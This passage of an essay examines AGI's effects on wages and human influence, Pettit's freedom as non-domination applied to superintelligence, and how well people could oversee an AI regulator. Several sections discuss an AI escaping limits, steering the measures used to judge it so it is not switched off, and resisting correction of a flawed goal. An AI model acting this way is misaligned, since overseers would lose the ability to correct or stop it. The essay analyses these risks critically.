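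In the model, the amount of any kind of work that gets done is L + Q/α, where L is human labour, Q is compute, and α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human labour. Work that seems to need a human touch has a high α. Restrepo imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired. It might be too expensive to run, but he doubts that patients who could have the AI would insist on a human.

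He then separates bottleneck work, without which the economy can't keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed level without limiting growth. Producing energy, moving goods and advancing science are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, crafts and literature may be supplementary. Because the supply of human labour is fixed, growth would eventually stall if the economy left any kind of bottleneck work entirely to people. AI therefore ends up doing some of every kind. People can still do bottleneck work alongside AI, and they may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

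If all work is bottleneck work, total output in the long run is A × (Q + H), where A is what one unit of compute produces, Q is all the compute in the economy, and H is the compute it would take to replace all human workers. Before AGI, more machines usually make workers more valuable, because production needs both. After AGI, workers add to output as a fixed extra stock of chips would, which is why the formula adds H to Q. A worker whose job would take 50 units of compute earns what 50 units can produce, and this doesn't rise as the stock of compute grows. Workers in supplementary jobs that aren't automated earn less than the compute to replace them would cost, since otherwise their employers would automate the jobs.

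Labour's share of income is then H/(Q + H). Suppose H, the compute needed to replace everybody, is 100 units. When Q, the economy's compute, is also 100 units, workers receive half of all income. With 900 units they receive 10%, and with 9,900 units they receive 1%, though their wages are the same in all three cases. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers could one day perform 10^54. Even at the higher figure for the brain, eight billion brains would be less than one part in 10^26 of that total. But he puts the capacity of all existing computers at about 10^21, well below that of the world's brains together, so his result describes a distant limit, not the next few years.

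Restrepo and Smith agree that workers keep some value because compute has other uses, but disagree about pay. Smith expects the value of those other uses to rise without limit as society gets richer, which would pull wages up. In Restrepo's model, compute can do everything that growth requires, so doubling it doubles output and leaves the value of each unit of compute unchanged. For Smith to be right, something besides compute must keep raising that value. Scientific progress could do that. Restrepo includes it in an extension of his model, where AI-driven research raises the output of human work too, but labour's share of income still shrinks towards zero.

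Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a "no-AGI zone", reproduce the old economy there and earn their old wages. In an efficient market, they must therefore earn at least as much by staying. He notes that this argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for land and energy, which is very close to Yudkowsky's objection. Restrepo replies that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor", but this reply works only for people who do own them.

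In *Discussion*, a commentary on Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo compares an AGI economy with one that has no compute, but today's workers already use computers and might lose from a move to full automation. The owners of AI companies might also become powerful enough to stop paying workers what their work is worth. A shortage of rare earth minerals could hold back growth whatever AI can do. Compute may also grow more slowly than the model assumes. The yearly improvement in microprocessors fell from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% by 2015–2018, although the graphics chips used for AI kept up their pace for longer. Finally, some work may be valuable because a human does it, and compute cannot replace that. People watch athletes, for example, partly for the human struggle.

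Slower growth in compute would delay the result, and demand for human performers would preserve some well-paid jobs, but neither would make people essential again. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, while "in the AGI world, we would not be missed." In his model, people can have jobs without being needed. Everybody could have work and earn more than today, and a general strike would still achieve almost nothing.

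### How influence could drain away

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and companies need people to work for them and buy from them. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that this dependence is one of the main reasons institutions serve people. People can influence institutions directly by voting and shopping, but the need for human labour and thought protects them even when they aren't trying to exert influence. If AI took over both, that protection would disappear. Kulveit and colleagues call the result "gradual disempowerment".

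*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a critique of such scenarios, summarises how the process would run. In the economy, companies replace workers with AI, and then the managers who make decisions. In culture, AI produces more and more of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses. In politics, an efficient AI bureaucracy governs with little need for citizens to take part. The changes reinforce one another, because a company with no human staff can still lobby, and a government that depends on its taxes has good reason to listen. This can happen without any AI seeking power, and each step may look sensible by itself; a ministry that lets AI draft its rules, for example, may well get better ones.

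Countries that live off oil offer a partial test. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, argues that governments with oil money have less reason to look after their citizens because they don't depend on their work. It exaggerates in claiming that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since both governments have spent heavily on their citizens. But those citizens have little say in how they are governed, so the comparison is better evidence that people can lose influence than that they would become poor. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* also notes that governments could use AI's wealth to give everybody an income. Norway has a lot of oil too, but it was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions can survive the change if they are strong beforehand.

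In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson doubts that all of humanity would lose influence this way. When wages disappear, the income goes to the machines' owners, who are human. They could have AI invest for them, and governments could tax any income that AI systems were allowed to keep. People with money would also decide which AI-made culture succeeds. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement. Davidson thinks a few people would probably end up with most of the power. He guesses that this outcome and a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals are each about ten times more likely than everybody being disempowered by AI that does what its makers intend.

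Ownership is the most obvious source of influence that doesn't depend on labour, but it may not last. Beren Millidge, in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within two centuries they were minor players, even in countries that had no political revolution. The new wealth came from factories and railways, whose founders often started with small loans, and aristocrats would have found it hard to invest in every promising business in advance. Even if newcomers capture only 1% of the value in each round of investment, the original owners' share falls to half after 69 rounds, and faster growth makes the rounds shorter. Millidge still expects most people to live better than they do now, even as their share of the economy shrinks.

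The comparison is weak in one respect, because the aristocrats lost ground to other people, who had the right to own factories. AI systems would need a similar right, or a way around the law, to build up fortunes. Davidson sees no reason why competition would lead to this, since an owner can let an AI make money without letting it keep any. But Millidge also observes that shareholders have little control over managers who know far more about the business than they do, and this gap in knowledge would widen if the managers were AI systems. Ownership might protect people's income much better than their influence. British taxes, for instance, still go to His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king has no say in the rates or in how ministers spend the money.

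It would also protect people very unequally. *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, partly because they could hire better money managers. Cheap AI advice might reduce that advantage, but it wouldn't help people who have no money to invest.

Votes are more equal, and they don't depend on having a job. Pensioners in rich countries mostly do no paid work, yet governments are reluctant to cut their pensions because so many of them vote. But an election result takes effect only if officials, police and soldiers act on it. Until now those have been people, who can refuse an unlawful order. A president who lost an election but commanded an AI police force and civil service wouldn't need their consent. Votes and laws can therefore protect people whose work isn't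 needed, but that protection still depends on rulers needing human cooperation. Laws could require government AI to obey courts and election results even against the wishes of whoever holds office, and people have the best chance of passing such laws while governments still need them. The paper on taxing AI makes the same point about its own proposal.

Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out the resistance that slows it, such as political movements, conflict and changes of mind. People also react to what they expect. Just as a rumour of failure can ruin a sound bank, the belief that AI will soon make people powerless could set off a political struggle long before that happens. History supports him on this point, since English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him,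 and it later replaced James II.

Davidson likewise expects people to respond as the problem becomes visible, perhaps with AI's help. A slow change gives them time to respond, but it also removes some of their means of doing so. Workers can shut down a country by striking when AI has taken a tenth of the jobs, but probably not once it has taken nine tenths, so early resistance is likely to matter most. The argument better supports the claim that most people could lose influence to a small group of owners and officials than the claim that every human would lose it to machines, though the two outcomes might feel much the same to somebody outside that group.

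### When people stop needing one another

People also depend on each other outside work and politics. *Superintelligence and the Decline of Human Interdependence*, a short, openly speculative talk, predicts that AI's greatest effects will come from tools that serve human interests "too well" rather than from machines that threaten human survival. People will have fewer reasons to turn to one another if a tool can teach, advise, entertain and comfort them better than other people can.

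This differs from losing a job, because the people who stop needing somebody may be her own family and friends. A man who asks an AI about his divorce, his tax return and his bad knee gets good answers at any hour, so he doesn't call his sister, a nurse who used to answer such questions. He may be better off, but she loses a chance to help him. If everybody makes the same reasonable choice, people will get better help but lose the chance to help each other. That loss may be painful for people who wish to be needed, and it also has practical effects. People put up with difficult relatives and make peace after quarrels partly because they expect to need help again.

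Less dependence can also be a gain. Earning their own wages made it easier for many women to leave bad marriages, and state pensions freed many old people from relying on their children's goodwill. Dependence on one person who can withdraw help at will is often a form of domination, and an AI that offered another source of help could end it. People also value each other for more than services. A friend who no longer needs to borrow a ladder may still come to dinner, and parents usually stay interested in their children after the children stop needing them.

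Nobody knows how much friendship and family life would survive on affection alone, because people have never lived without needing each other's help. But if AI met most needs, people would still depend heavily on the AI systems and on whoever controlled them. When neighbours depend on each other, each has some leverage over the other, because both will eventually need a favour. People would have no such leverage over an AI that needed nothing from them.

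## Would a kind superintelligence still be a master?

People without any leverage could still live well if the AI systems they depended on were benevolent. But Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, doubts that a benevolent AI would leave people in charge. In *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), Hinton said that a "very benevolent, superintelligent AI" would push people aside only when its mission required it, but that it would often take control if it were much smarter than they are, "because that's the way to get stuff done." Such an AI might do no harm by any ordinary measure, but people might still have a grievance, depending on what it means to be free.

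### Freedom as the absence of a master

On one familiar view, people are free when nobody stops them from doing what they want. Isaiah Berlin called this negative liberty in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, which made the idea standard. Philosophers also call it freedom as non-interference. A superintelligence that left people alone would take none of this freedom away.

Philip Pettit thinks this answer overlooks people like Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald has enormous power over her but doesn't interfere with her choices. According to Prospect's *Just freedom*, Pettit thinks Nora still isn't free, because Torvald has this power over her. Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's image for the same idea, in which open doors aren't enough for freedom if a doorkeeper can close one "more or less without cost."

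Pettit calls his own conception freedom as non-domination. He holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it

1. is able to interfere with the other,
2. can do so arbitrarily, and
3. has this power over choices that the other could otherwise make.

Domination comes in degrees because power over someone can cover some of their choices and not others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can be dominated even if nobody has total power over them. An AI that ran only the electricity grid would dominate people less than one that also ran the courts and the hospitals.

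Interference is "arbitrary", in the technical sense used here, when the powerful party can interfere or not as it pleases, and nothing forces it to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. Such interference need not be random or unreasonable. Pettit later preferred to call it "uncontrolled", meaning that the person interfered with has no control over it. It is therefore possible to interfere with someone without dominating them. If an alcoholic asks a friend to lock her drinks cupboard, and he does so on her terms, he interferes with her choices without becoming her master.

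The same reasoning explains how people can live under laws and still be free. Pettit says they must be able to contest the laws more or less effectively, through a public process open to every interest and every part of society. Sparrow says that power must be "hostage to reason". A government has to justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and it has to give way if they don't accept them. A ruler who listens and then does as he likes meets only half of this requirement.

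Pettit also proposed an everyday "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without grovelling or flattery. He later added a "tough-luck test", which people pass if they can put an unwelcome public decision down to bad luck rather than somebody's ill will. Sparrow remarks that an AI is unlikely to have eyeballs, and that looking into its security cameras would reassure nobody. More seriously, the eyeball test assumes people can sense when somebody has power over them, and a polite, helpful system might never make them feel it.

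Not everyone accepts that unused power makes people unfree. The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer, who defends the older view, argues that power takes away freedom only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. He imagined a giant who is much stronger and cleverer than his neighbours and could easily rule them, but who hates the idea and goes to live alone in the hills. It seems odd to say that this giant has made anybody less free. A follower of Pettit can reply that the neighbours' freedom depends entirely on the giant's mood.

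I doubt the disagreement matters as much for AI as it does for giants, because nobody could be as sure of a superintelligence's character as Kramer's readers are of the giant's. People on Kramer's side would still worry that a superintelligence might interfere, and would treat that as a risk to reduce. Pettit would think people had already lost freedom because it had the power to interfere.

### Sparrow's argument and three ways out

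Sparrow applies Pettit's account to the best outcome that Minsky could imagine. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. People are free only if nothing dominates them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in people's choices dominates them, even if it never does so.
4. Even a benevolent superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices.
5. So people should not want a benevolent superintelligence to exist.

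Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, researchers should reconsider whether to work on AI, because making it friendly would not solve the problem of domination. He expects people to pander to the AI, as pets do to the people who feed them, even if it never used its power. He thinks they would also find it harder to make plans while worrying about how it might respond.

Most attempts to escape the conclusion deny that a benevolent AI's interference would be arbitrary, for example because it might interfere only when this was in people's interests. Suppose it stopped a man from marrying someone who would have made him miserable. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that such help is compatible with freedom only if the man could have refused it. Pettit would call the AI paternalistic, because it puts its own view of the man's interests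 above his.

The AI might instead ask people what they wanted and carry it out, acting as their civil service rather than their parliament. Sparrow admits that "there is something in this", since AI can clearly be a useful tool for people's own ends. But consultation protects people only if they can enforce the result. Citizens can ultimately overthrow a government that ignores them, whereas most writers on superintelligence assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. If they are right, it would follow people's wishes only as long as it chose to.

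The last option is to build an AI that never wants to harm anyone. Sparrow distinguishes an AI that *will* never act against people from one that *can't*. If people are protected only because the AI doesn't want to hurt them, they are still subject to its will. An AI that couldn't want to hurt them would leave them free, but Sparrow questions whether such an AI would be an agent, or truly intelligent. He also doubts that people could impose such limits on a superintelligence's desires. If they did, they might fix in place a mistaken idea of people's interests.

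His doubt about agency is weaker than the practical doubts. The philosopher Morgan Luck observes that most of us are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes us less than agents.

It is also too broad to say that people are unfree whenever something could overpower them if it wanted to. Every democracy with an army has soldiers who could seize power if enough of them wanted to, but it would be strange to call all its citizens slaves. The usual explanation for why they are free is that a general who attempts a coup needs thousands of other people to go along with it, and many of them may refuse, so part of what prevents the coup is outside the general's control. A single superintelligence with its own factories and robots wouldn't need anybody's cooperation, so Sparrow's claim fits it better than it fits any human ruler. But intelligence alone doesn't guarantee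 that nothing could stop a system, and the claim fits much less well if several independent systems can stop one another or if people keep control of the hardware.

Another response is to deny that an AI can be anybody's master. Hamilton reports that Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that algorithms have no will and so can't dominate people. Government by algorithm might reduce domination, because it leaves fewer decisions to officials who may be hungry, proud or in a bad mood. Sparks and Jayaram add that people must be able to challenge the results, or the algorithm may pass on its makers' will. Their argument is plausible for a program that scores loan applications. But a superintelligence that made plans and resisted interference would act so much like somebody with a will that it would hardly help people to be told it had none. If it only carried out orders, whoever gave the orders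 would be the master.

Whether the AI is "somebody" may matter more if the grievance is about rank. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) responds to a critic who thinks the real evil is subordination and describes its absence as having no other individual as master. People depend on the weather for their food without feeling that the weather is above them. They might come to see an AI the same way. They would then have less to resent, but they would be no better able to contest what it did.

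### What if the master were God?

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) grants that a benevolent superintelligence would probably dominate people and asks whether this would be so bad. The answer affects whether building one is worth the risk. People board planes despite a small chance of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best they could expect was a hijacking that everybody survived, they could decide to stay at home without asking about the odds of a crash. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, once said that people want to be the family pet and be taken care of all the time. Sparrow sees that life as like the hijacking, a bad outcome even though everybody survives.

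Luck's main argument applies Sparrow's reasoning to God instead of AI. It assumes only a God with at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the superintelligence would have. Such a God could interfere in anybody's choices. If a good AI would still be a dictator, so would a good God. God might listen to people before deciding, but they couldn't overthrow God if they disliked the decision, and nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. So people who accept Sparrow's argument should also hope that God does not exist. Luck expects many readers to resist this conclusion, including some who don't believe in God but wish they could.

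Luck adds that Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures" could keep up the kind of republic he recommended. Luck admits that Pettit may just have been saying how hard this is for humans.

Some people will accept the conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for example, wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hopes there is no God, so the argument has no force against him. For everybody else, it relies on a certainty about God's character that nobody could have about an AI's. Luck borrows the philosopher Richard Swinburne's idea of a God who knows which action is best and, being free of irrational influences, always does it. Such a God is good by definition. A superintelligence would be good only if its makers had succeeded in making it so, and people would have to judge this from its behaviour. Someone can therefore hope that a perfectly good God exists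 without wanting a company to try to build a perfectly good superintelligence. Luck also cites experiments in which thinking about God made people more accepting of AI, but if people do confuse the two, that is a reason for caution.

Luck then compares two imaginary futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps humanity develop technologies that slowly corrupt people, despite the AI's efforts. They become decadent and fearful, and to protect their life of luxury they decide to attack any alien civilisation that has superintelligence or is close to having it. In one future the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other the AI can overrule people, and it stops them before the attack. The second future is clearly better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it.

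Luck concludes that people should want to be optimally free rather than maximally free, meaning they should have as much freedom as possible while something can still overrule them for the right reasons. A good overseer would use this power sparingly, because interference does some harm even when it prevents a wrong. Luck thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child a little too harshly, but right to stop a parent from burning the child with a cigarette.

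This is a good objection to the idea that freedom outweighs everything else, which Sparrow's argument seems to need. Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. But the story of the aliens supports less domination than Luck suggests. The AI steps in there to protect others from humanity, and Pettit's followers object to humans dominating aliens too. A police officer who stops an assault interferes with the attacker, but the officer isn't the attacker's master if the law binds them both. An AI that could only block attacks on others would have saved the aliens without any power over how people lived at home. (It may be impossible to limit a superintelligence to that one task, in which case the choice really would be between Luck's two futures.)

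Luck also leaves out a third future, in which the AI overrules people by mistake and nobody can stop it. Whether people should want an overseer depends on how often such mistakes would happen compared with rescues. He ends by saying he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

### Children and competent adults

Luck's more ordinary example is parenting. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should have some power over their children that nobody fully controls. To remove that power, the state would have to intrude on families so much that children would lose care and intimacy, which matter more to them than freedom from domination. She adds that parents should still choose the least dominating way of raising their children. If Gheaus is right, domination is sometimes acceptable.

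However, her defence depends on facts about children. Toddlers don't understand dangers such as traffic. As they learn, their parents' power over them shrinks, and good parents look forward to the day when their children no longer need it. In the meantime, doctors, teachers and courts can step in if the parents treat them badly. Adults under a superintelligence would already understand everyday dangers like traffic. Its power over them would not end when they reached a certain age, and perhaps nobody outside the relationship would be strong enough to help them.

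Luck concedes that it may be permissible to dominate children but not adults, because children are vulnerable in ways adults aren't. He notes that someone could argue that humans are too immature to govern themselves, but he doesn't argue this himself.

We don't normally decide who may run other people's lives by comparing their abilities. A brilliant economist has no right to manage her neighbour's savings, even if she would do it far better than he does. The philosopher David Estlund calls inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge the "expert/boss fallacy". Adults get control of their own lives by passing a threshold, which is roughly that they can understand their main options and take responsibility for the results. They would still pass it if a superintelligence existed, even though the gap between it and them might be much wider than the gap between an adult and a toddler.

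But the threshold may depend on the stakes. Being competent to drive a car doesn't make an adult competent to keep a nuclear weapon, and governments don't let people keep one. If technology became as dangerous as in Luck's story, many more decisions might be unsafe for any human to make alone. That would be a reason for strict rules about those decisions, but adults can still vote against strict rules and challenge them in court. So the better argument for giving an AI authority over adults would make it something like a safety regulator, which has to answer to somebody, rather than a parent.

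### An override that people can't use well

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) examines an AI regulator of roughly this kind. The superintelligence has authority over one defined area, such as checking that countries obey a treaty, and human governments keep all other powers. They must renew its mandate periodically, and they can suspend, replace or dissolve the regulator. Rost assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job. Formally, people in this arrangement have most of what Pettit asks for.

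Rost argues that in practice they may have very little, because having an override is not enough if people are unable to use it. He compares the AI with a central bank, which also knows more than the politicians who supervise it. The bank publishes its minutes, its officials have to explain themselves to legislators, and politicians can replace its leaders. If one of these checks is weak, another may still work, but all of them depend on legislators being able to tell, with help from their own economists, whether the bank is doing well.

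Rost calls the condition behind this *cognitive comparability*, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. He thinks political theorists never stated it because it has always held. If it failed, the checks would fail together, because people couldn't follow the AI's reasons and so couldn't question it usefully or know when to dismiss it.

More openness would solve only part of this problem. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges keep using COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, even though its developer kept its workings secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits. Publishing the code would have let people understand how the program worked, because COMPAS is a simple statistical model. Openness would not help with reasoning that humans couldn't follow even if they could see all of it.

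Formal checks can be weaker than they look, even among humans. In 2012, twelve national parliaments used a European Union procedure to object to a proposed law on collective action by workers. The procedure only required the European Commission to review the proposal. The Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among member governments.

The power to switch off an AI has some value even if people can't use it well. People can switch off an engine without understanding it, and an AI that could lose its position would have a reason to keep them satisfied. However, satisfying people isn't always the same as serving them. If they learned how well the AI was doing mainly from the AI itself, it would in effect decide whether they switched it off. Rost adds that it could foresee and influence the measures people used to judge it. People might also find, as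 Minsky feared, that they depended on the AI too much to turn it off.

A superintelligence might respect the override even though it could get around it. Rost compares this to Cincinnatus, whom the Romans made dictator in 458 BC during a military crisis, and who gave up his powers after sixteen days. But Cincinnatus had to go on living among Romans, who could have made him regret staying in office. If an AI had nothing to fear and stepped down only because it was decent, its subjects would still depend on its goodwill, as Nora depends on Torvald's.

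I think Rost asks for more similarity between minds than some checks require. Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it. Somebody who could never solve a hard sudoku can confirm in a minute that a finished one is correct. Rost discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people to do what they already have good reason to do. People can judge that from the authority's record without knowing its reasoning. If an AI promised to halve deaths from malaria, people could count the deaths. But this method fails for many of the most important decisions, because the results take decades to appear, nobody can say what would otherwise have happened, or the AI's decisions change what people want.

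Rost anticipates the complaint that he has rigged the test by applying standards from democratic theory to something democratic theorists never had in mind. He answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards. That's fair, though it isn't surprising that human institutions do better on tests designed for them. He also considers only a single AI. Several systems with different aims might check one another and point out each other's mistakes, but people would then have to decide which to believe.

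### Mothers instead of assistants

Hinton told an industry conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that AI systems much smarter than people would find ways around any attempt to keep them submissive, Egan reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. He said they might control people as easily as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with sweets. He proposed giving them something like a maternal instinct, because a baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*.

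A mother controls most of her baby's life, though the baby has some power over her because its crying gets her out of bed at night. She decides what the crying means, what the baby eats, where it lives and who may hold it. This suits a baby, for the reasons Gheaus gives, and the baby will grow up. The people in Hinton's picture are already adults, and they would stay under this kind of control permanently.

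Hinton gives a reason to think the AI's care would last. Most of these mothers, he says, wouldn't want to lose the maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. Instrumental convergence would help people here, since an AI that cares about them has a reason to resist any change that would make it stop caring. But an AI with a slightly mistaken idea of care would have the same reason to preserve that idea, and might resist people who tried to correct it.

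Hinton doesn't claim to know how to build a protective instinct into AI. In October 2026 he was asking whether one could survive in a system that can change its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton, telling CNN that this was "the wrong way to frame it". She called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said that no human should ever be asked, or choose, to give up their dignity. This is close to Sparrow's objection. But Li was talking about AI as a powerful tool, while Hinton's proposal is for systems too capable to remain tools, so they may disagree less about dignity than about what kind of machine is coming.

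Yann LeCun, then at Meta, described Hinton's idea as a simplified version of his own plan for AI with explicit objectives and hardwired guardrails. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, the guardrails would include empathy, subservience to humans, and many simple rules, such as not running people over. LeCun compared the guardrails to the drives evolution gave parents. He noted that these drives also lead people to protect helpless animals of other species, including some they might otherwise eat.

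LeCun and Hinton both want AI to care about people, but they disagree about obedience. LeCun wants AI to be obedient as well, while Hinton wants it to be caring because he expects obedience to fail. If LeCun's hardwiring worked, the AI could not turn against people, and that is the only case in which Sparrow agrees that people would stay free. Hinton is planning for the case in which the hardwiring fails. LeCun's remark about animals can also be used against him, because many people who would rescue a lost piglet also eat pork.

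### Animals with a citizen's rights

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and the political philosopher Will Kymlicka argue that people owe dogs, cows and other domesticated animals much more than kindness and should treat them as citizens. They reason that humans brought these animals into their society, bred them to depend on it, and left most of them with nowhere else to go. The animals therefore belong to the community, and its laws should consider their good as well as ours.

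Donaldson and Kymlicka don't regard dependence as shameful. They draw on work about people with severe intellectual disabilities, who can often show what they want if somebody who knows them well helps interpret it. Animals can do this too. Domesticated animals would be citizens with rights to medical care, legal protection and a share of public space, and representatives would speak for them when governments made decisions. Wild animals would have something more like sovereignty over their own territory, and people would mostly leave them alone.

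This is a better model for humans than Minsky's pets. How well an ordinary pet lives depends on its owner's character, but a dog with a citizen's rights could count on inspectors and courts to restrain a bad owner. People living among many AI systems might have such rights against each of them and, unlike a dog, could state their complaints in words. The treatment of wild animals also has a counterpart in the scenario where humans keep the Earth and AI settles the rest of the galaxy.

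In *Zoopolis*, though, all the judges and inspectors are human. If humans as a group took away the animals' citizenship, the animals could do nothing about it. Their rights would protect each animal from its owner but leave them all dependent on humanity's goodwill. Humans might be in the same position in a society run by much more capable machines, like the Culture in Iain M. Banks's novels. No single machine could mistreat them as long as the other machines upheld the law. That might be enough for somebody who cares only about interference. To be free in Pettit's sense, people would also need a way to hold the machines to account when the machines agreed among themselves.

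## What a partnership would require

A partnership between people and AI would have to meet three conditions. Each side must contribute, so that the results would be worse without it. Each must end up better off than if the two had left each other alone. And each must be able to hold the other to account, by demanding reasons and imposing a penalty if the reasons aren't good enough.

A relationship can meet the first two conditions and fail the third. A landlord may provide the land and a tenant farmer the work, and both may live off the harvest. But if the landlord can evict the farmer at will, only the farmer has to worry about giving offence. Partners don't have to be equals, however. A junior partner may own 1% of a law firm, but she can inspect the accounts and sue the other partners if they cheat her.

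### What people would contribute

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider compared the partnership he hoped for to the one between a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree can't reproduce without the insect, which depends on the tree for food. Licklider tracked his own work in 1957 and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments to a common scale, then learned what he needed from them in a few seconds. He wanted computers to take over that kind of work. People would choose the goals, come up with hypotheses, judge the results, and handle rare situations that no program covered.

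Licklider conceded that machines alone would probably do most of the thinking in the distant future, and he described human-computer symbiosis as a "fairly long interim" before then. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would be able to solve important military problems by themselves in about 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though Licklider added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years". He also pointed to large control systems in which people already did only the jobs that engineers had failed to automate, but he didn't count these as symbiosis because the people were there to help the machine.

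Chess has already been through such an interim. Some of the world's top players competed with computer help in León, Spain, between 1998 and 2002, and in eight "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, teams could use computers however they liked. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years, using a stronger program from 2013 to evaluate the moves. The mixed teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the stronger program's top move, but slightly fewer than half of the top places for the size of their errors. People probably added something, but how much depends on the measure.

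In centaur chess, where humans and programs play as a team, the human's main contribution was often to decide which program to trust when two disagreed, according to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024). Chess programs later became so strong that this choice no longer helped. Choosing between programs has since become useful again because the best ones now work on quite different principles, but another program makes the choice.

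In correspondence chess, players have days to think about a move and may consult programs. Of the 136 games in the 32nd world championship, 119 ended in draws. *Stockfish vs. Stockfish* (2023) counts only three real wins, excluding the games of a player who withdrew and a resignation in a level position. One-move blunders decided two of the three. Players do still occasionally contribute original ideas. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a player describes a new twelfth move that was "human inspired and computer confirmed", which others had missed because it seems at first to lose a piece. But when both players have excellent programs, a good idea seldom decides the game, though a careless mistake can still lose it.

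Chess suits machines unusually well, so evidence from other tasks matters more. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a gap of 0.64 standard deviations), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

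The average combines very different results. When people were better than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same procedure for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to overrule the AI only if they are good at the task themselves.

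Two years later the same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text and images. This time AI agents did most of the searching, reading and calculating, and the researchers checked samples of the work. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Teams again beat people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, teams again did worse than the better partner working alone (g = −0.35). Teams did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a job, but this finding is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

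If this pattern continues, people will improve the results of fewer tasks as AI gets better. They could still be useful in some tasks where the AI is more accurate, because accuracy scores don't measure whether a person catches a rare disaster or makes sure that somebody is responsible. But a person who can't recognise a fake review is unlikely to notice when a program misjudges one.

Choosing what the work is for seems different, because it isn't mainly a matter of skill. Even if an architect can predict exactly which house a couple will like, the couple still has the right to see the plans and refuse them. People could likewise keep contributing goals and consent no matter how capable AI became. But the architect needs the couple's approval because they own the land and can hire somebody else. A superintelligence would need people's approval only if they had similar power over it, so this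 contribution depends on the third condition.

### What each side would gain

An AI can gain from a partnership only if it has goals or interests of its own. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein assume that it has goals, whether or not it has feelings. They consider AI systems that can plan, have goals that partly conflict with their owners', and are strong enough that neither side could be sure of winning a fight. This level of strength resembles the middle range of ability that Bales calls the Goldilocks zone.

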